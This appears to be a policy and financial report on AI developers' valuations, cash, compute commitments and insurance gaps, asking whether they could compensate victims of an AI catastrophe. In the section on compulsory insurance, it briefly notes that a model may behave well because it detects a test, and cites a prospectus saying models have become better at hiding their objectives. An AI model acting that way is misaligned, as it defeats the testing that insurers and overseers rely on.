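| Anthropic | September 2025 | $183 billion | Funding round |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $380 billion | Funding round |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $965 billion | Funding round |
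| Anthropic | November 18, 2026 | $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion | Listing price, $83 a share |
| Anthropic | November 19, 2026 | $1.3 trillion or $1.75 trillion | First close, $97.17 a share |
| Anthropic | December 3, 2026 | $1.6 trillion or $2.2 trillion | Close, $121.04 a share |
| xAI | December 2024 | About $50 billion | Funding round |
| SpaceX, including xAI | February 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Merger |
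| SpaceX, including xAI | June 2026 | Nearly $1.75 trillion | Listing price |
| Alphabet | End of 2024; end of 2025 | $2.3 trillion; $3.8 trillion | Stock market |
| Meta | End of 2024; end of 2025 | $1.5 trillion; $1.7 trillion | Stock market |
| Microsoft | End of 2024; end of 2025 | $3.1 trillion; $3.6 trillion | Stock market |

OpenAI's valuation rose eightfold in about two years. Anthropic's rose even faster and passed OpenAI's with its May 2026 round (Your AI Reference, 2026). SpaceX is mainly a rocket and satellite company, so only part of its value comes from xAI. When the two merged in February, xAI accounted for $250 billion of the combined $1.25 trillion valuation.

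### One share price, two valuations

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, valued the company at up to $1.02 trillion. On the same day, Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026) gave a figure almost 40 percent higher. Both used the top price of $78.

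Reuters multiplied the price by the outstanding shares, the ones that already exist. Nolan's figure is fully diluted, so it also counts unissued shares such as those promised to employees. Dividing each valuation by the price gives the approximate number of shares behind it:

- outstanding: $1.02 trillion ÷ $78 = 13.1 billion shares
- fully diluted: $1.4 trillion ÷ $78 = 17.9 billion shares

Private funding rounds usually quote the fully diluted value. On that basis, Anthropic's value rose about 45 percent in under six months. Comparing May's $965 billion with Reuters' $1.02 trillion, which is not fully diluted, would put the increase at only 6 percent. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is also best compared with Anthropic's fully diluted value, the higher of its two figures.

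The difference of nearly five billion shares matters to investors because it affects how much of the company's future profits each share will represent. It hardly affects someone with a damages claim, because the company gets little or no cash when employees receive their shares.

### How far can the price move?

In late October, Tully (2026) expected the listing to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. One existing shareholder thought about $1 trillion was more realistic, according to Deutscher. The research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic already held more than $120 billion in cash, so this estimate left very little value for the rest of the business.

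Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17. In the following week they fell as low as $73.85 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On December 3 they closed at $121.04, 64 percent above that low (AiSeek, *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*, 2026).

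The next morning the shares touched $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market's opening, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026). That drop reduced the total value of the outstanding shares by about $130 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its listing.

These swings are partly because investors have little information to base a valuation on. The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) points out that established technology companies have years of public results, while Anthropic has a short record and no listed company quite like it.

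The listing also came during a wider sell-off. Between October 6 and November 20, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 47.5 percent and the Nasdaq index fell 17.9 percent, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). There had been no AI disaster, but investors were worried about the cost of data centers, stricter rules after the midterm elections and turmoil in Nvidia's management.

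### Cash at Anthropic and OpenAI

Tully reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. Both draw on the same prospectus, whose accounts ran to the end of June. The most likely explanation for the $9 billion difference is that the larger figure includes investments with more than a year to run, or cash that the company can't freely spend. The $122 billion figure is the safer measure of what Anthropic could pay out quickly.

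The listing then roughly doubled the total. Anthropic (2026) sold the public 1.127 billion shares, including an extra 147 million that its banks had an option to buy. Headlines gave the total raised as $119.5 billion, but Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, notes that this includes shares sold by co-founders, who kept about $2 billion. With the company's own proceeds from overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026), the sum is:

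- cash and short-term investments at the end of June: $122 billion
- Anthropic's part of the public sale: $91.6 billion
- private sale to business partners: $26.0 billion
- total: $239.6 billion

If the starting figure is $131 billion, the total is $248.6 billion. Neither total accounts for the banks' fees or what the company has earned and spent since June.

Anthropic was founded in 2021, yet even before the listing it held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). It could now clearly survive the sudden $20 billion liability that Trout used as a test in 2025.

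Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules, yet its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash. Most of the loss came from notes that investors could convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a cost although it paid nothing.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it is private and does not publish its accounts. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and $11 billion in November, and Deutscher reports that another $9 billion may follow. Amazon pledged $50 billion of the March total, but $35 billion of that depended on conditions OpenAI had yet to meet.

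OpenAI has also been spending much more than it earns. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122 percent. That implies an operating loss of about $7 billion for the quarter, or $28 billion a year at the same rate. By the end of September, its annualized revenue had grown to $50 billion. OpenAI probably has tens of billions of dollars in the bank, enough to pay a large claim, but it depends more than Anthropic does on further money from investors.

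### Compute commitments

Anthropic's first public prospectus, in October 2026, listed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion. The company can't cancel $441 billion (70 percent) of this and must pay it whether or not it uses the computers. A week later, it amended the prospectus to report $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Nearly all of this is for computing and data centers. If 70 percent of the larger total also can't be canceled, the company would have to pay about $627 billion regardless of use.

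These payments stretch over as much as 20 years, so the gap between $895.4 billion and $240 billion doesn't show that Anthropic is insolvent. Spread evenly over 20 years, the commitments would cost about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Nolan. The company can afford the contracts if its revenue keeps growing, or perhaps even if it levels off, but not if a disaster forces it to withdraw its models.

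Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could therefore leave after paying roughly $3.75 billion. But SpaceX could also leave after an accident, and without those computers Anthropic would find it harder to earn the money to pay claims.

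OpenAI has committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers, according to a July report that Deutscher cites. Even if it could cancel half of that, the rest would far exceed what it raised in 2026.

### Why Anthropic owns so little equipment

Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million. Google spent about 200 times as much in the second and third quarters together. Anthropic's figure is low because it rents most of its computing. Partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy and install the chips and charge Anthropic for their use, so this spending appears in its accounts as a running cost. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and paid $5.6 billion for computing.

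Renting let Anthropic grow without first finding the money for data centers. It also means that creditors would have few chips or buildings to sell if the company failed. In one arrangement that Cape Fear Advisors describes, a separate entity bought chips from Google with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. That entity owns the chips, and its lenders would have a claim on them before Anthropic's creditors.

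Anthropic is beginning to buy more of its own equipment. Tully reports that in some new data centers it will pay for the chips while another company runs the building. Chips and other gear make up around 80 percent of the cost. This will turn some of Anthropic's cash into machines, which would have some resale value because other developers could use them. But Google expects its servers to last only about six years, and the price of Anthropic's machines would also fall if an AI disaster reduced demand for computing everywhere.

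### Cash and capital spending at the large companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

| Company | Cash and marketable securities, end of 2025 | Capital spending forecast for 2026 |
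|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $127 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Amazon | About $123 billion | $220 billion |
| Meta | About $82 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Microsoft | About $90 billion | $170 billion |

Each of the four is spending more in one year than it held when the year began. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also includes SpaceX, which plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, more than the $75 billion it raised in its June listing. Of these five companies, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

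The large companies are still much better able to pay than these figures suggest, because they could halt their capital spending. Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $9.1 billion after $51.4 billion of capital spending, so its operations brought in about $42 billion. Microsoft's operations brought in almost $183 billion in its latest financial year. Most of this money comes from advertising, software and cloud services, which could continue after an accident with an AI model, much as BP's other wells kept producing after the Gulf spill.

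However, Alphabet couldn't stop all its spending at once. At the end of September it had $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. A long spending freeze would also damage its cloud business. Still, with $42 billion coming in each quarter, it could pay a $100 billion claim over a few years without selling shares.

### Who gets paid first?

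A solvent company pays its bills as they fall due, which favors suppliers, who invoice every month, over victims, who may spend years in court before they can collect. A developer that lost its revenue could spend much of its cash paying for unused computers before the first victim won a case.

If the company files for bankruptcy in the United States, the law sets an order:

1. Secured lenders have first claim on whatever the company pledged to them, and the owners of leased equipment can generally take it back.
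2. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including the bills of suppliers who keep working with the company. Some wages and taxes follow.
3. Ordinary creditors then share what remains in proportion to their claims. They include victims with claims for damages, holders of unsecured bonds, and suppliers with unpaid bills or broken contracts.
4. Shareholders receive anything left over.

In a liquidation, claims for fines and punitive damages also rank below those of ordinary creditors.

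Victims and most computing suppliers would therefore have equal rank. A bankrupt company can walk away even from a contract it could not otherwise cancel, but the supplier then has a claim for its losses. Suppose that Anthropic had $240 billion in cash, no secured debt and nothing else of value, and that victims had claims of $100 billion. What they received would depend heavily on the suppliers:

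| Suppliers' claims | All claims | Paid per dollar of claims | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $1.00 | $100 billion |
| $220 billion | $320 billion | $0.75 | $75 billion |
| $441 billion | $541 billion | $0.44 | $44 billion |

The bottom row is close to the worst case for those seven contracts. A supplier normally has to limit its losses by finding another customer, and in 2026 there was plenty of demand for computers. The middle row assumes suppliers recover half their money that way, though they would recover less if the disaster hurt the whole industry. American law also caps a landlord's claim for a broken lease of land or buildings at between one and three years' rent, which would reduce some data center claims, but there is no such cap for computing service contracts.

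If the company tried to stay in business, suppliers could recover more than victims, even though their claims have the same rank. To keep a contract, a bankrupt company must pay what it already owes under that contract and make later payments on time. An AI developer can't operate without computers, so it would pay the suppliers it needed in full and offer victims a share of what was left.

Money in a separate trust for victims would largely avoid this problem, because suppliers generally could not claim it.

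### Why a company can't spend its share price

To raise money from its own stock, a company has to issue new shares and find buyers. To raise $100 billion at $121.04 a share, Anthropic would need to sell about 830 million new shares, which would increase the number outstanding by roughly 6 percent. At the November low of $73.85, it would need to sell about 1.35 billion, an increase of 10 percent.

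Buyers of so many shares usually want a discount. The market price comes from trades in a small part of the company, and the public offering covered only about 8 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares. The listing was the largest ever and took months to prepare, yet the company sold its shares for 15 percent less than their closing price on the first day. At the closing price, it would have received about $20 billion more.

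The listing is also evidence that a developer can turn a high valuation into cash. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in a falling market, within a month of publishing its prospectus. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so the founders could agree to sell many more shares without giving up control. A government that demanded a very large trust fund from a developer in good times could probably get it.

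After an accident, the same company might not be able to raise the money at any price. New investors would know that their cash was going to victims instead of new products, so they would pay only for what the business was still worth. Suppose that a developer worth $1.5 trillion needs $200 billion for claims:

- If the accident did not affect the value of the business, new investors would want about 13 percent of the company in return for their $200 billion.
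- If the business were worth $500 billion after the accident, they would want 40 percent.
- If it were worth $150 billion, owning the whole company would not repay them, and the sale would fail.

How far the value fell would depend on the cause. A customer's misuse of one model might lead to a lawsuit and some damage to the developer's reputation. An accident that led governments to ban a whole class of models could take away most of the developer's revenue, and the shares of every other developer would probably fall too. The company would then be asking for more money from investors who had just lost money on all of them.

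Lenders would have similar doubts. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia might have a reason to help Anthropic, since they bought its shares and also sell it computing. But they could protect themselves by securing their loans with the company's remaining assets, which would put them ahead of the victims in bankruptcy.

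## What financial assurance stands behind AI developers today?

Victims of an AI disaster would depend mostly on the developer's own money for compensation. Developers carry little insurance for an event of that size, and none of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe requires them to have any. The Financial Times' *Insurers balk at multibillion-dollar claims faced by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) gives the best public figure for OpenAI, up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of liability insurance that an American nuclear site must carry.

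### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover an AI catastrophe, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation* (2026). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

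Capacity is the amount of risk that insurers can take on, which depends on their capital. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the combined surplus of American property and liability insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion, almost 15 times as much. Insurers could not have paid for a disaster of that size even if they had sold the cover. But the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, which the industry could absorb. Anthropic's warning is right about the worst cases, but insurers could still cover many smaller ones.

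Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing as a whole plays down the danger.

Anthropic also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage," according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the full amount. The Financial Times found that Anthropic was using some of its own funds. It could afford to because it had just raised $13 billion from investors, and the settlement was about 12 percent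 of that.

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI discussed setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and forming a captive insurer, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers. Either plan would leave the loss with OpenAI. The money would count as posted only if OpenAI gave up control of it, for example by placing it in a trust.

Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses that fall on others, a promise called an indemnity. AI developers commonly give one to business customers, agreeing to defend them if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. No separate money backs them, so if one faulty model harmed thousands of customers at once, the indemnities could draw on the same cash that other victims needed.

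### What ordinary policies cover

Developers usually hold several kinds of liability insurance that might pay for harm involving AI:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if an AI agent gives a customer wrong information, writes faulty code or makes a bad financial transaction.
- General liability insurance may pay if AI built into a physical product injures someone or damages property.
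- Cyber insurance occasionally pays if an AI agent creates a security flaw or makes a data breach worse.

Few of these policies mention AI, but insurance brokers expect them to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations, according to Trout's 2025 article. American courts tend to side with the policyholder if the wording is ambiguous. Insurers call this "silent" cover, since they may owe money for a risk they never priced.

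Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude several kinds of catastrophe: warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could fall under two of those exclusions. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim suffers a data breach and its customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

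Insurers have begun to remove the silent cover as well. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Losing Berkshire's cover would matter especially, because few insurers have as much capital to back a large policy. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, has also introduced two optional AI exclusions.

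*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, in which most insurers' policies still don't mention AI.

Trout fears that the first AI catastrophe could make insurers withdraw all at once. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers $32.5 billion, they cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects then stalled because banks often would not lend without that cover, and the federal government had to intervene.

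Startups including Armilla, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), are trying to fill the gap with insurance written specifically for AI. Their coverage limits run to tens of millions of dollars. AIUC has offered up to $50 million, a thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. These policies suit a software company that wants to reassure cautious customers about its AI product, but they would do little to compensate the victims of a disaster.

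Insurers have good reason to keep the limits low. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that they could handle a large loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one AI provider's mistake. Insurance works best when few policyholders claim in the same year, and a fault in one widely used model could lead all of them to claim together.

### What the AI laws require instead

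The main AI laws do not make a developer post a bond, buy insurance or join a pool. They rely on plans, reports and audits:

| Law or agreement | Main duties of a large developer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
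| European Union's AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | None, because the commitments are voluntary |

Six companies have signed up to the White House commitments: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but makes Illinois the first state to require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

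The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic, with revenue of about $81 billion a year, takes in $1 million every six and a half minutes. The maximum European fine would be about $2.4 billion at that revenue. But fines go to the government, so even a large one does not compensate victims.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A large developer must publish its approach to managing such risks, but it does not have to show that it could pay $1 billion. By contrast, before drilling in federal waters, an offshore oil well operator must prove that it can pay at least $35 million.

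The European AI Act requires the independent bodies that certify certain high-risk systems to carry insurance, but it does not require this of developers. Separate European rules on defective products apply from December 9, 2026, and cover software, including AI. An injured person will not have to prove that the producer was careless. Producers still do not have to carry insurance, so a victim could win the case and find that the company cannot pay.

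Trout nevertheless sees laws like SB 53 as a step toward a working insurance market, because insurers need information. The precedent is cybersecurity, where once the law required companies to disclose data breaches, the companies and their insurers had less to gain from hiding breaches and put more effort into preventing harm.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Trout's proposal borrows from Price-Anderson, under which American reactor owners insure one another. It applies to a narrow group of catastrophic accidents and would work roughly as follows:

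1. The law makes the developer liable for such an accident whether or not it was careless. Victims claim only from the developer, and its liability has an upper limit.
2. Developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that they own together. Each pays premiums based on its activity and its risk.
3. If they fail to do so, the government makes insurance compulsory and has insurers offer it through a joint company.
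4. The government covers losses too large for private insurers and charges developers a fee that reflects the risk.

A mutual would insure its members and monitor them. Trout expects it to model possible disasters, inspect safeguards and pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone. No member could control its board, because the mutual would need to be independent to do this work.

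Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its parent. A captive has little power to refuse its parent's plans. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks. Without such a ban, the largest companies would probably insure themselves, and smaller developers would have to pay very high premiums or go without cover.

Trout argues that the government already bears the risk of a huge disaster, even without a formal guarantee, because it could not credibly refuse to help the victims or rescue a vital industry. Developers currently get that protection free. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) also recommends a federal guarantee modeled on Price-Anderson, introduced in stages. Allen mainly wants to help businesses adopt AI, whereas Trout also wants insurers to restrain developers.

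Trout acknowledges that such a guarantee could easily become a subsidy if the fee were too low. The fee would depend on estimates of events that have never happened, and developers would have a strong interest in low estimates. Tobacco companies succeeded in getting appeal bonds capped, which suggests that lobbying could greatly influence the fee.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (400 reactors running for one year, for example), while a government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

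That is impressive, but it is one success, and reactors are easier to insure in one respect. A reactor changes little over decades, so experience with it stays useful. AI developers release new models every few months, and an insurer may have to price a model quite unlike those it has studied. Trout replies that insurers can cheaply test an AI model by trying to make it misbehave, which no one can do with a working reactor. Such tests should help with misuse and common faults, but they would help less with a model that behaves well because it detects the test. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its models have become better at hiding their objectives.

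### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), addresses disasters so large that no court could make the developer pay for them afterward. Weil proposes that courts charge developers for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a related but smaller accident occurs.

Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of harm, and accidents of this kind happen 1,000 times as often as a $1 trillion disaster with the same cause. If each accident cost the developer an extra $1 billion ($1 trillion divided by 1,000), developers would on average pay for the disaster before it happened. Since many companies could not pay these sums, Weil would also require liability insurance, with more cover for systems that could do more harm. A developer that could not find an insurer would not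 be allowed to release the system.

American law makes this difficult in three ways. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior, and Weil wants them available without either. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they would be 100 times the compensation. California bars insurers from paying punitive damages, so the compulsory policy would not cover them there. A legislature could change the rules on behavior and insurance, but the Supreme Court's limit rests on the Constitution.

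A jury would also have to estimate how likely a small accident was to become a catastrophe. Experts could disagree by a factor of 100, and the award would vary by the same factor. But under Weil's approach, the court would at least have some evidence from a real accident about what went wrong. A regulator setting an insurance fee beforehand would have to make the same kind of estimate with less evidence.

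### The lesson of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurance would make AI much safer. Their paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws on the record of cyber insurance. For years, cyber insurers relied largely on annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. These gave insurers a poor basis for telling careful companies from careless ones, and so for rewarding good security as many people had hoped they would.

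Liability insurance can even discourage learning. After a cyberattack, an insurer may send lawyers who stop the investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because written findings could help someone sue the company. This may save the insurer money but leave the company vulnerable to the same attack.

Trout accepts much of this and agrees that insurance needs help from the law. If victims did not have to prove that a developer was careless, developers would have one less reason to hide evidence. Cyber insurers have also improved, and many now scan customers' systems continuously and require specific protections, such as a second login step. A mutual with only a few members could study each developer far more closely than a cyber insurer can study thousands of small businesses.

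The debate is mainly about whether insurers can change a company's behavior, and less about whether they can pay. An insurer that knew nothing about AI safety could still compensate victims if it had enough capital. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against replacing regulation with insurance than against requiring a developer to secure money for victims.

### How much cover?

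Few proposals name an amount. One exception came in October 2020, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to make operators of high-risk AI systems buy liability insurance. Parliament proposed capping their liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or certain other economic losses. The Commission never proposed the insurance requirement. Those caps might be enough for an accident with a delivery robot, but they are far too low for the disasters that frontier developers worry about.

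The most useful larger figure is $20 billion, Trout's upper estimate of the cover one company could buy. The largest single property or liability policies appear to be in the low billions, and some companies hold several. The $20 billion is an estimate of what insurers might supply, not of the harm an AI system could do.

Trout assumes that property and liability insurance costs an average of 2 to 3 percent of the sum insured each year. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million to $600 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's current revenue. The actual price could be several times higher, because insurers charge extra for unfamiliar risks that could wipe out much of their capital. Even at Trout's rate, a developer with $1 billion of revenue would spend 40 to 60 percent of it on the same cover, so a uniform requirement would favor the biggest companies.

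*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes extending coverage beyond what insurers will sell by making the other large developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another, but the coverage would still depend on promises from companies whose shares might all fall together.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and roughly $240 billion afterward. A $20 billion policy would add about 15 percent to the first amount and about 8 percent to the second. The policy could still be worth more to victims than these percentages suggest, because suppliers with claims on the company's cash generally could not claim an insurer's payment.

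## How large is the gap?

Past financial assurances are small compared with the value of the leading AI companies, which is itself small compared with the cost of the worst harms. BP's $20 billion fund for the Gulf oil spill was 1.6 percent of OpenAI's November 2026 valuation. That valuation was about 8 percent of one published estimate of what the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States.

### The figures

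Anthropic's value is the hardest figure to settle. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found 13.09 billion outstanding shares in the company's November 10 filing. The enlarged offering raised the count to roughly 13.4 billion, worth $1.1 trillion at the $83 listing price. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) gives a value of over $1.3 trillion at about $97 a share, which fits the same count.

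Adding employees' options and stock units brings the total to about 16.2 billion shares, worth $1.35 trillion. But the Associated Press's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. That count must include something else, perhaps shares set aside for future awards. The calculations below use $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

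They also use the listing price, which Anthropic itself announced, because reports of later prices conflict. AiSeek gives a closing price of $121.04 on December 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) gives $91.88 on December 4, after a rise of 11 percent that day, which implies a December 3 close of about $83.

BP was worth about $189 billion before the accident, based on figures from Associated Press (2010). Its shares closed at $60.48 on the day of the explosion, and the company had lost $102.63 billion in value by the time they traded at $27.69. That is a loss of $32.79 a share, which implies that BP had the equivalent of 3.13 billion shares. PBS reported that BP was worth $140 billion a year later, after losing almost $50 billion, which implies a similar starting value.

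| Input | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's claims fund | $20 billion | June 2010 | The White House |
| BP's market value before the accident | $189 billion | April 20, 2010 | Calculated from Associated Press |
| Exxon's security during its appeal | $6.75 billion | 1990s | Los Angeles Times |
| Price-Anderson total for one accident | $16.3 billion | July 2025 | Calculated from NRC |
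| All American decommissioning trusts | $100 billion | 2024 | Callan |
| EDF's fund | $53 billion | June 30, 2026 | EDF |
| Constellation's trusts | $20.5 billion | June 30, 2026 | Constellation Energy |
| OpenAI's valuation | $1.25 trillion | November 6, 2026 | Deutscher |
| Anthropic's valuation, existing shares | $1.1 trillion | November 18, 2026 | Calculated from Bot Mutiny |
| Anthropic's valuation, wider count | $1.5 trillion | November 18, 2026 | Associated Press |
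| Anthropic's cash | $240 billion | June accounts plus November share sales | Tully; Anthropic |
| SpaceX's valuation | $1.75 trillion | June 2026 | Listing price |
| Alphabet's value; cash | $3.8 trillion; $127 billion | End of 2025 | Stock market; company accounts |
| Microsoft's value; cash | $3.6 trillion; $90 billion | End of 2025 | Stock market; company accounts |
| Meta's value; cash | $1.7 trillion; $82 billion | End of 2025 | Stock market; company accounts |
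| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $210 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Fitzgerald |

### Past sums beside today's valuations

Dividing each past sum by a valuation gives the precedent ratio:

| Past sum | Type | OpenAI | Anthropic, existing shares | Anthropic, wider count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon's security | Promised | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Price-Anderson total | Promised | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
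| BP's fund | Paid | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Constellation's trusts | Posted | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| EDF's fund | Posted | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| All American decommissioning trusts | Posted | 8.0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

EDF's fund, the best precedent for what one company can set aside, is less than 5 percent of either developer's valuation. Even the trusts that 51 American utilities built up over decades total less than a tenth of either valuation. Some funds in finance are larger. The American Deposit Insurance Fund's $137 billion equals 11 percent of OpenAI's valuation, and the margin held at the world's clearing houses would be a much larger share. But thousands of banks and trading firms supplied that money, mostly to protect their own customers and one another.

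The ratios can change within days, because each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of its existing shares by about $13.4 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, and at $81.91 on November 24, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. That drop over three trading days cut Anthropic's value by about $200 billion, ten times the size of BP's fund, and raised the fund's precedent ratio from 1.5 to 1.8 percent.

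### How long would $20 billion last?

Spending is a steadier yardstick than a share price. The four largest spenders put over $210 billion into capital projects in the 92 days of the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate they get through:

- the Price-Anderson total in about 7 days
- BP's fund in about 9 days
- EDF's fund in about 23 days
- all the American decommissioning trusts in about 44 days

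Amazon alone spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, according to Fitzgerald, which is equivalent to spending BP's fund every 23 days. Companies that can finance construction on this scale could also finance a $20 billion bond, which would delay some data centers by a few days or weeks.

The past sums look larger when compared with a single company's cash. BP's fund equals 8 percent of Anthropic's $240 billion, EDF's fund 22 percent, and the American trusts 42 percent. The trusts hold more than either Microsoft or Meta had in cash at the end of 2025.

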